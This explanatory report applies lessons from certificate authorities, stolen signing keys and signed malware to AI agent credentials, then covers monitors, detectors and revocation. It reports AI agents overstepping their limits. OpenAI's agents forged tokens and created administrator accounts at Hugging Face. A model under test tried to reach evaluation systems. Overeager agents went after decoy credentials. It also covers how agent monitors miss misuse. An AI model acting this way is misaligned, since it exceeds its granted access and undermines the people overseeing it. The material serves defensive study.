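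The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, two months after the restored test exposed the breach. Replacing its certificates took longer. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and some that the Dutch tax administration used were exempt even from the final round of revocations in November. The tax administration took extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

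### Publishing every certificate

The DigiNotar breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates. It works like this:

1. The CA submits a certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate.
3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate, and many browsers reject the certificate unless at least two logs have recorded it.
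4. The site's owner, or a monitoring service, watches the logs for certificates in its name and raises the alarm if it sees one that it didn't request.

A log combines its entries into a single signed root hash. If the log's operator later removed or changed an entry, anyone who had kept the earlier root hash could prove it.

A CA can still issue a false certificate, but browsers will reject it unless it appears in the logs, where the site's owner can see it. If browsers had required logging in 2011, Google could have found DigiNotar's false certificate when it was issued, without waiting for a Gmail user to report it.

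Google caught a case this way in 2015, when it found certificates for its own domain that Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued without permission. Symantec said they were for testing. After further problems with Symantec's checks, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018, by which time Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting website certificates that Entrust issued after November 2024, because they were concerned about its compliance with security standards. There was no report of an intruder. Cloudflare said Entrust would keep serving customers through another certificate authority, SSL.com.

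Most browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, while Symantec's and Entrust's customers had months to prepare. One reason is that nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were fraudulent. Size probably matters too. Abruptly dropping a large CA would break many legitimate websites, so a widely used issuer can survive mistakes that would put a small one out of business.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

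Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Someone who could use one of them to impersonate the service might have seen which sites people looked up, or sent people to the wrong sites.

Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It also said the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare couldn't verify this but found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Fina had revoked five of the 12 within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for nine to 102 days.

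All 12 certificates were in the public logs, but the first public alarm came more than 18 months after the first certificate, in a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare runs a log itself and sells a service that warns customers about certificates in their names, but its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not turned on alerts for all of its domains.

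Cloudflare received two private reports, on 2 and 3 September, and misjudged both. Its staff responded only after a public report reached a certificate mailing list. Zhang (2025) also posted a public account, *Incident Report*, on 3 September, noting that three of the certificates were still valid.

The response was quick once Cloudflare understood the problem. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, and Fina revoked the last of them within 19 hours. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but the default root stores of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not, so people using those defaults were never at risk.

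Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate is in the Certificate Transparency logs, but most software that looks up addresses does not. Fina could have kept its certificates out of the logs and that software would still have accepted them. Certificate Transparency works well when the software checking certificates requires it and somebody reads the logs, but neither condition fully held here.

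### The Microsoft key from 2016

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials using tokens it had signed itself. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group, which several sources link to the Chinese government, had obtained a Microsoft signing key. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and the related personal accounts of more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

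Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced such keys by hand, and in 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The stolen Microsoft key was meant only for personal accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had created one place to look up the active keys for both personal and business accounts, but it didn't properly update the software that checked tokens. As a result, its business email service verified a token's signature without checking whether the key was valid for business accounts, and it accepted tokens signed with the personal key. Together, the stolen key and this flaw gave access to essentially any account on Microsoft's cloud email service.

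The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day an alert they had designed, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert used a log that recorded each time a program opened items in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers with a more expensive licence, and few of those customers examined it closely. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft.

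Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Microsoft discovered only on 26 June that its own identity system had not issued the tokens. A forged token passes the same checks as a real one, so investigators may look for a careless user before they suspect the issuer.

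After Microsoft disabled the stolen key, no legitimate system used it any longer, so any token signed with it had to come from the intruders. This let Microsoft search its records for victims with much more confidence. The victims often had less detailed records. The Commerce Department hadn't bought the more expensive licence that included the detailed log, and Microsoft could switch the log on only for future activity.

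When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. It had considered 46 explanations, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it had said publicly that the key probably came from an old file that Windows had saved after a crash. It later found no evidence that the file had contained the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

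The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had safeguards Microsoft lacked. The case also shows the limits of giving agents credentials that last only minutes. A short lifetime restricts what a thief can do with a stolen token, but someone with the signing key can make new ones.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

An attacker who steals a software publisher's signing key can make malicious code look trustworthy. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies. Windows treated those components as the companies' own software.

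Intruders at the software company SolarWinds got malicious code signed without stealing a signing key. They broke into the system that built its network-management software and added the code before SolarWinds signed the result. Thousands of customers installed the signed update in 2020. Its signature correctly showed that the software came from SolarWinds.

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), investigated how common signed malware was outside such famous attacks. They started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged, and one in 67 carried a signature. Many of the signed files were adware or similar nuisances from publishers using their own certificates. The researchers removed these, kept only files that at least 20 antivirus programs flagged as malicious, and found 189 with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates.

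Kim and colleagues judged that 72 of the certificates had probably been compromised, usually on the grounds that they had also signed legitimate software. Eight publishers confirmed the compromise, and five of them hadn't known about it. Another 27 certificates had gone to criminals who impersonated real companies or used shell companies, so the CA had failed to check who was applying. The oldest signed malware dated from 2003, seven years before Stuxnet's discovery.

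The strict filter makes the 189 cases convincing, but the count is a poor guide to the total. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them signed after 2017. Trusted CAs had issued 11,797 of the certificates used on malware. The researchers could determine how criminals had obtained only 536 of these. Of those, 238 involved stolen keys and 298 involved deceiving the issuer, 184 with the identities of real companies or people and 114 with invented identities.

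Most owners seem not to notice a theft. Zhao and colleagues found that owners kept using 78% of stolen certificates to sign legitimate software. Malware signed with stolen keys took an average of 66 days to detect, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity. Both studies probably underestimate the problem because they could include only malware that antivirus companies had found.

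A signed program can remain valid after its certificate expires if a trusted service recorded the time of signing. This helps people who install old software, but it also means that malware signed with a stolen key can remain valid unless the CA revokes the certificate. CAs had revoked only 24% of the certificates in the 2017 study and about 18% of those in the 2026 study, though the difference may come from how the researchers chose their files.

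Valid signatures also gave files a trusted position. Kim and colleagues say antivirus programs often skipped signed files to save time.

### When the mathematics fails

Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, disguised itself as a Windows update without stealing Microsoft's signing key. It exploited a weakness in MD5, an old method for computing hashes. Software usually signs the hash of a document and not the document itself. If H is the hash function and two different documents m and m′ satisfy

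H(m) = H(m′),

then a signature on m is also valid for m′. Engineers call such a pair a collision. A secure hash function makes collisions practically impossible to find, but MD5 had stopped being secure years earlier. Researchers had publicly shown in 2008 that a collision could produce a false CA certificate.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the route Flame used has been largely closed since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013. The long delay was avoidable, since MD5's weakness was public and safer hash functions were available. Cryptographic methods often stay in use because replacing them means updating every system that relies on them.

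On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

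Three days earlier, three US government bodies had likewise said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the same discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) had separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the change.

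The statements don't specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, so it is too early to say what they mean for agent credentials. If a practical attack on a widely used signature algorithm followed, an attacker could forge credentials without breaking into the issuer. The issuer would have no theft to detect, and a new key for the same algorithm would be just as weak. Relying parties would have to stop accepting signatures made with that algorithm.

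Replacing a signature algorithm would be easier for some agent credentials than for others. A company can update the service that signs its agents' tokens, and the old tokens will soon expire. Signed model files may stay in use for years, so publishers would have to sign them again. Attestation could be hardest to change if a chip's signature algorithm is built into the hardware.

### How well the comparison fits AI agents

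The comparison with certificate authorities is strongest when one key can make many credentials. A thief who steals the signing key of the identity service at Maria's company can make a token that names the expenses agent, Maria and any scope the payroll service recognises. Proof of possession doesn't prevent this, because the thief can tie the forged token to their own secret key. OpenAI's agents used forged tokens in much this way at Hugging Face. A stolen attestation key would similarly let an attacker make false attestations.

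In the payroll example, separate checks on the model files and hardware might still expose the thief, because the company's identity service doesn't sign those. This is a good reason not to let one issuer vouch for everything.

Two safeguards from the older cases also apply well to agent credentials. The payroll service can accept each issuer's tokens only for the agents and accounts that issuer is responsible for, a limit Microsoft's email service failed to enforce. The company can compare the tokens its services have accepted with its issuer's records, as DigiNotar's daily test compared certificates with office records. A forged token would be missing from the issuer's records, unless the intruder could also alter them.

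| What fails | Earlier case | Equivalent for agents | How well the comparison fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the issuer | DigiNotar | An intruder makes the company's identity service sign false tokens | Well |
| Someone steals a signing key | Storm-0558 | A thief makes tokens in any agent's name | Well |
| The issuer is careless | Fina | An identity service registers agents without checking them | Partly, since few agent issuers answer to an outside body |
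| An honest publisher signs something harmful | SolarWinds | A publisher signs a model that contains a backdoor | Well |
| The legitimate holder misuses a genuine credential | None of these cases | A misled or misaligned agent acts within its scope | Poorly |

Public logs are harder to adapt to agents. A company's agents may use thousands of tokens a day, and publishing them would reveal whom the agents work for and what they do. It would be more practical to log the issuers' public keys and other long-lived credentials, as Sigstore already does with certificates for signing models. But Certificate Transparency relies on owners recognising false entries in their own names. Cloudflare struggled to do that for its certificates, and a company that can't list its own agents would find it harder.

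The comparison with agent credentials is weaker because a certificate authority (CA) vouches only for names. DigiNotar's false certificate was useful only to someone who could also intercept people's traffic, whereas a forged agent token may let its holder immediately pay a supplier or read a payroll record. However, an agent's token can have a narrow scope, while a website certificate does not limit what the site does.

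A bigger difference is that most CA reforms are designed to find false credentials, while the misled expenses agent's credential is genuine. A perfect CA would have issued the same credential and a perfect public log would record it correctly, so the history of certificates offers no remedy for this problem.

A few companies control the root stores that most browsers use, so they can make those browsers reject a bad certificate authority's certificates for billions of people, even if the authority objects. No comparable group decides which issuers of agent credentials other companies should accept. After learning of a breach at a partner's identity service, each business that accepts the partner's agents has to find and change its own settings.

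One advantage of having no central list is that a company can accept only the few agent issuers it needs, whereas a browser trusts dozens of CAs that its user has never heard of. A company's administrator can also switch off a compromised issuer faster than browser makers could agree to drop a CA. The risk will grow if companies start accepting agents from strangers through shared lists of trusted issuers, because those lists would carry the same risk as root stores and might have no one to police them.

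Software signing may therefore be a better guide than the web to what will happen with agent credentials. Zhao and colleagues describe it as more closed and opaque than the web's certificate system. Researchers have no complete public record of signing certificates to search, platforms keep their own root stores, and nobody has an official list of all the organisations that can issue certificates. The web's reforms depended on browser makers that could see the certificates, set conditions and refuse the ones that failed. Agent credentials so far have no equivalent of those browser makers.

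## Detecting an authenticated agent that misbehaves

When the misled expenses agent asks for the managing director's payroll record, it passes every login check. To notice the problem, the company needs a record of what the agent did and something to compare it with.

Security researchers had this problem with people long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) includes two groups with valid credentials among those that intrusion detection should catch: attackers using a stolen identity and insiders abusing legitimate privileges.

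### Signals that remain after login

| Signal | What the company must record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from usual activity | Each action, with the agent's name, the time and the order | All four routes, if the misuse looks different from ordinary work |
| Access that doesn't fit the task | The task and its limits, any approvals, and the object and recipient of each action | All four routes, including a thief whose requests match no task |
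| Use from an unexpected place | The machine and network address behind each request | A stolen credential, or an agent working from outside its usual machine |
| Use of a decoy credential | Where each decoy is, and every attempt to use it | A thief, or a hijacked or misaligned agent looking for more access |
| A credential missing from the issuance log | Every credential issued and every credential accepted | A forged credential |

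Unusual activity exposed both Storm-0558 at the State Department and OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI. But companies have long struggled to detect misbehavior by their own employees this way. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, explains that people's habits change, so analysts must keep adjusting the model of what is normal for each person. Analysts also need to know the person's role and current task to distinguish malice from unusual but legitimate work. Detectors still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

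Comparing access with the task is more promising for agents. The payroll service's log already contains the employee's number. If it also contained Maria's instruction, software could detect that the managing director has nothing to do with a colleague's train fare. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) propose twelve fields for each logged event in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, the state before, the state after, and a label for how far to trust the source. The software around the agent has all of this at the time of the call, so recording it takes little extra work.

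Who writes the log also matters. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual paper without test results, distinguishes an agent's report about itself from a record made by a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. An action with no logged approval may still have been approved, because the logging may have failed. Brömme therefore wants monitors to report such cases as unknown and to record which version of the rules applied at the time.

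Checking where a credential is used from is most useful against thieves. The security software company Elastic has rules that raise an alert when one access token is used from several network addresses, or when a long-lived key is first used from a new one. A misled agent working on its usual machine would trigger neither rule, though a misaligned agent might if it moved to another machine. UK AISI describes a model taking a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

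A decoy credential, or honeytoken, looks like a real key but has no legitimate use. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, calls any interaction with one an unambiguous policy violation. A thief who tries a stolen decoy also reveals where they are operating from, even if nobody noticed the break-in.

Calling a decoy alarm "unambiguous" slightly overstates the case for agents. The bait in Anthropic's Siren tests resembled a decoy, and models often tried to access it while doing ordinary work. The company therefore can't tell from a decoy alarm whether a thief or an overeager agent set it off, though it would want to know about either. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because an agent that misuses only its own token never touches a decoy.

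Issuance logs, whether public like Certificate Transparency or internal to a company, can expose forged credentials but not the misuse of genuine ones. Elastic's rules for clusters also flag the creation of service account tokens, which could expose an intruder who gets the real issuer to create one.

### Variable behaviour, but a written task

A monitor can learn the fixed paths of conventional software, but an agent may do the same job differently each time. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent may correctly consult the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order, but a detector that had learned only one order would flag the other. TraceAegis therefore learns which steps can be reordered, then checks whether the steps make sense together. Sending a patient with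 foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist would fail that check.

Behaviour alone may not even distinguish an agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents, compared an agent with a "behavioural twin" that ran the same script and connected in the same pattern. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. A tool's behaviour also can't show whether the company has authorised it, because that depends on identity and policy.

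Agents are easier to monitor than employees in one respect, because they act through tool calls that a gateway can log in full, whereas much of an employee's work happens in conversations and thought. TraceAegis needs only the tool-call logs, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. An agent also usually has a written task, so a monitor can check whether an action serves that task as well as whether it is unusual.

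However, the written task often leaves out important limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved the deletion. When the researchers specified that only the user's own files were in scope, the checker blocked the same action.

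Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The checkers' failure to catch such actions therefore reflects missing instructions as much as poor detection. Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same developer didn't solve the problem. Stating the scope cut the share of out-of-scope actions that the checkers approved from 67–92% to 8–26%. With the scope stated, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 repeated tasks. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the added statements from the same answers they used for marking.

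Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a related weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the change history.

Better logs and clearer tasks may not be enough as models change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

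### Tests of detectors in 2025 and 2026

Few independent evaluations of detectors exist. Most researchers test a detector they built, often on data they also made. Yang and colleagues, however, tested other people's products. *TrajAD* (2026) also points to a shortage of datasets that contrast normal agent runs with abnormal ones.

The table includes another research system, *Tether* (2026), which enforces written rules by watching the requests an agent's programs make to the operating system.

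| Evaluation | Data | Misuse caught | Harmless activity flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in each of two scenarios, healthcare and procurement | F1 score of 0.93 and 0.96 | Included in the F1 score |
| Kekatos and colleagues | 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs, recorded in AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 143 out-of-scope and 217 authorised actions | 7–46% | 10–37% |
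| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same recorded actions | 74–92% | 2–3% |
| *Tether* | 344 harmful runs, plus honest runs, from two benchmarks | 100% | 4.7% |
| Anthropic, testing its own product | 52 overeager actions and 10,000 tool calls, all from real work | 83% | 0.4% |

An F1 score combines the share of misuse that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. If those two shares were equal, a score of 0.96 would mean catching 288 of the 300 abnormal procurement runs and wrongly flagging 12 of the 1,300 normal ones, about 0.9%. Nearly one run in five in that dataset was abnormal, far more than any working company should expect.

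Kekatos and colleagues replayed old recordings of agent runs through a monitor that required earlier approval for risky actions, such as payments and deletions. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, it caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely make payments. A narrower rule flagged only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% and detection from 79.2% to 70%. Across all the successful attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful step in only 52.4%.

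*Tether*'s perfect detection rate covers only runs within the scope of its policy, so it shows how well detection can work once someone has written good rules. The same test included Claude Code's auto mode, which on one benchmark caught 86.9% of harmful runs and flagged 35.3% of honest ones, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own test. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic counted single tool calls, while *Tether* counted whole runs. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a run of about 110 calls would have a 35% chance of at least one. The tasks also differed, and *Tether* was comparing a rival product with its own.

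Researchers also disagree about using general-purpose models as detectors. *TrajAD* found that they struggle to recognise abnormal runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) cites F1 scores of up to 0.95 for such models but calls them too slow for real-time use because each judgement takes more than half a second. Performance evidently depends heavily on the dataset, so none of these rates can safely be assumed to hold for an expenses agent.

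### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Even a detector much better than those in the table could overwhelm the people who use it. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day and ten of them are bad. A detector catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones. It raises about ten true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If B means that a session is bad and A that the detector raises an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

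P(B | A) = P(A | B) P(B) / [P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B)]

= (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098.

About 1% of alarms are therefore real. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare bad sessions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

At *Tether*'s false alarm rate of 4.7%, a detector that caught all ten bad sessions would still wrongly flag about 47,000 of the 999,990 good ones each day. For half its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one good session in 100,000.

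Axelsson reached the same conclusion with a small computer installation that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained.

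A company can tune a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but the detector will usually miss more misbehavior. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), one detector setting produced no false alarms in tests on a coding agent but caught only 11.3% of failed tasks. The tests covered task failures rather than misuse, but the same trade-off applies.

The usual remedy is to have people review the alarms. OpenAI does this for its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). A model reads each session after it ends and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. Axelsson doubted that people would keep paying attention if most alarms were false, but relied on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

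Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some closer evidence. In the study it describes, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its product, but the decline over a session is still what Axelsson feared.

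### Combining signals

A second signal makes alarms much more reliable if it is independent of the first. Suppose the company adds another detector that also catches 99% of bad sessions and flags 0.1% of good ones, and it investigates only when both raise an alarm. The second detector flags about one of the roughly 1,000 good sessions that the first flags. Both detectors catch an average of 9.8 of the ten bad sessions, so about 91% of the sessions the company investigates are bad.

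The second signal doesn't have to be that good. If it catches 70% of bad sessions and flags 1% of good ones, the company gets about seven true alarms and ten false ones. The company can investigate that many, but it now misses three of the ten bad sessions.

Independence here means that a good session that triggers one detector is no more likely than other good sessions to trigger the second. Detectors often don't meet this condition. At the end of the financial year, an expenses agent may work at odd hours and open records it rarely needs, so two detectors would raise false alarms about the same sessions. If the second detector flagged 10% of the good sessions that the first had flagged, there would be about 100 false alarms for ten true ones, and only 9% of alarms would be real. Brömme warns that separate sources aren't necessarily independent. They may share an operator or fail for the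 same reason, such as a faulty clock or a gateway that stopped recording.

The best signals to combine are therefore ones that depend on different facts. If it suspects credential theft, the company could check for an unfamiliar network address together with a request that matches no current task. The address does not help detect a misled agent, so the company might instead check for a request that fits the task poorly together with a payee it has never paid before.

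Auto mode uses two checks to detect overeager actions. The first is quick and cautious, and the second uses reasoning to review whatever the first flags. The second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The checks are not independent signals because both use the same information.

Narrowing the search to high-risk sessions can help as much as adding a detector. If all ten bad sessions were among 10,000 that involved payments, the original detector would raise only about ten false alarms, and about half its alarms would be real. The company would have to know in advance which sessions are risky, but it usually knows which of its agents can move money.

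The base-rate problem is also less serious when no person has to review the alarm. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another approach, so a false alarm typically leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode brings in the user or ends the session. A company can reasonably refuse one doubtful payroll request on fairly weak evidence. Withdrawing the agent's credential stops all of its work, so a false alarm there is much more disruptive.

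## Revoking credentials, signatures and attestations

If a company believes an alarm about a credential, it can revoke the credential or let it expire. Revocation means telling every relying party to stop accepting the credential. It can take effect within seconds, but it fails wherever the message doesn't arrive. Expiry works on every relying party that checks the date, but a thief can keep using the credential until then, so it helps only if the issuer gave the credential a short life. Websites have used both methods for decades, and their record is the best guide to how well they will work for agent credentials.

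### Lists, live checks and missing answers

The older way to revoke a website's certificate is a revocation list, a signed file in which the CA publishes the serial number of each certificate it has withdrawn. To check whether a site's certificate is on the list, the browser has to download the whole file. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the list for the median certificate was 51 kB and the largest list was 76 MB.

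The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids this download. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, but waiting for it delays the page, and the CA learns which site the visitor is opening. A website can avoid most of the delay by fetching the answer itself and attaching it to its certificate, a practice called stapling. In 2015, only about 3% of certificates came from servers that did this.

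With either method, the browser may get no answer. If it then refuses to open the page, a fault at one CA can make many legitimate sites unreachable, so most browsers accepted the certificate, a choice called soft-fail. But an attacker with a stolen certificate usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to use it, and anyone who can do that can also block the revocation check, so that a soft-fail browser accepts the certificate even if it has been revoked.

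Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, none both checked the revocation status of every certificate correctly and rejected certificates whose status was unavailable. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Chrome also used a short list that Google compiled and sent to users, but it contained only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations the researchers had collected.

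### The response to Heartbleed

Owners had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired certificates in that study, mostly because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public on 7 April 2014. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private key, without leaving a trace in OpenSSL's logs, so owners of vulnerable servers had to assume that someone had taken the key. They needed to install the fix, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old one.

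In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked how owners of the million most popular sites responded to the vulnerability. Three weeks after it was announced, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. Most owners who got a new certificate did not revoke the old one, so a thief with the old key could still impersonate the site.

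Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement. The delay came mainly from waiting for site owners to act, since the CAs had updated more than 95% of their lists within the previous day.

Many sites now replace certificates automatically, so these rates are probably too pessimistic for today's web. They may better fit long-lived agent keys, which someone still has to find in configuration files and replace by hand.

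### Shorter lives for web certificates

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority (CA), switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because a government could compel a CA to record which sites people visit. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only through revocation lists.

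Firefox has made such lists practical by compressing them. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system that collects all revoked certificates in the Certificate Transparency logs and encodes them in about 300 kB of downloads a day. The original lists total 300 MB. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks certificates on the user's computer, so the check reveals nothing to the CA and an attacker can't defeat it by blocking one request. All desktop users have had CRLite since Firefox 137. When Mozilla compared the two browsers, Chrome's list covered only about 1% of revocations.

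AI agents often connect through ordinary programs that have no equivalent of CRLite, the certificate revocation list that Firefox stores locally. According to a news article that Alan quoted in a Google Groups post, Linux programs have no standard way to share such a list. An agent's software may therefore accept a revoked website certificate that Firefox would reject.

Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and presents shorter lifetimes as a way to rely on it less. Industry rules don't require revocation lists or OCSP for certificates this short-lived, according to the forum thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"*. The six-day certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan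 to make them the default. Its standard certificates will go from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

Other CAs will also have to shorten the lives of their certificates. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where CAs and browser makers agree rules for certificates, approved a gradual cut in the maximum life from 398 days to 47. DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms that the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the next limits as 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

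The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained from the vote. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's objection that the last step is "too drastic" and that sites without automatic renewal might give up encryption. Small sites do face that risk, though they have until 2029 to prepare. Companies that run many agents have less excuse, because they already need software to issue the agents' credentials.

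### How much a thief can do before a token expires

The Hugging Face intrusion, which averaged about 163 actions an hour, provides a rate for estimating what an agent's token allows. If r is the number of actions per hour and L is the token's life in hours, someone who steals a token as soon as it is issued can take about

r × L

actions before it expires. The average hides busy periods. noze reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, or about 320 an hour.

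| Token life | Actions at the average rate | Actions at the busiest day's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 163 | 320 |
| 1 day | 3,900 | 7,700 |
| 160 hours | 26,000 | 51,000 |

A thief who steals the token at a random point in its life has, on average, half its lifetime left to use it. The count also measures opportunity rather than damage, since most of the recorded actions failed and one payment can do more harm than a thousand failed attempts. Even a one-hour lifetime may be too long, since OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of getting an administrator's token.

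Revocation lowers the total only if it takes effect before the token expires. If staff need d hours to notice the theft and the revocation needs s hours to reach relying parties, the number of actions is about

r × min(L, d + s).

The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days. By then, a one-hour or one-day token would have expired before anyone revoked it. Revocation would have been the only useful limit on the year-long tokens that OpenAI's package service issued.

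South suggests limiting how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. A token that allows 20 operations would run out after about seven minutes at the average Hugging Face rate, and a thief who worked faster would still get only 20. Keeping count is difficult when several services accept the token, because they need a shared counter and must decide what to do when they can't reach it, as browsers had to when they couldn't reach an OCSP server.

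Short token lifetimes don't limit access when the holder can get another token. A thief with a refresh token can keep requesting new access tokens, and a misled or misaligned agent renews its credentials as part of its normal work. Agents kept administrator rights in OpenAI's package service for nine days. At 163 actions an hour, nine days is enough for about 35,000 actions, whether each token lasts five minutes or a day. The company has to stop the renewals, which it can do only after noticing a problem.

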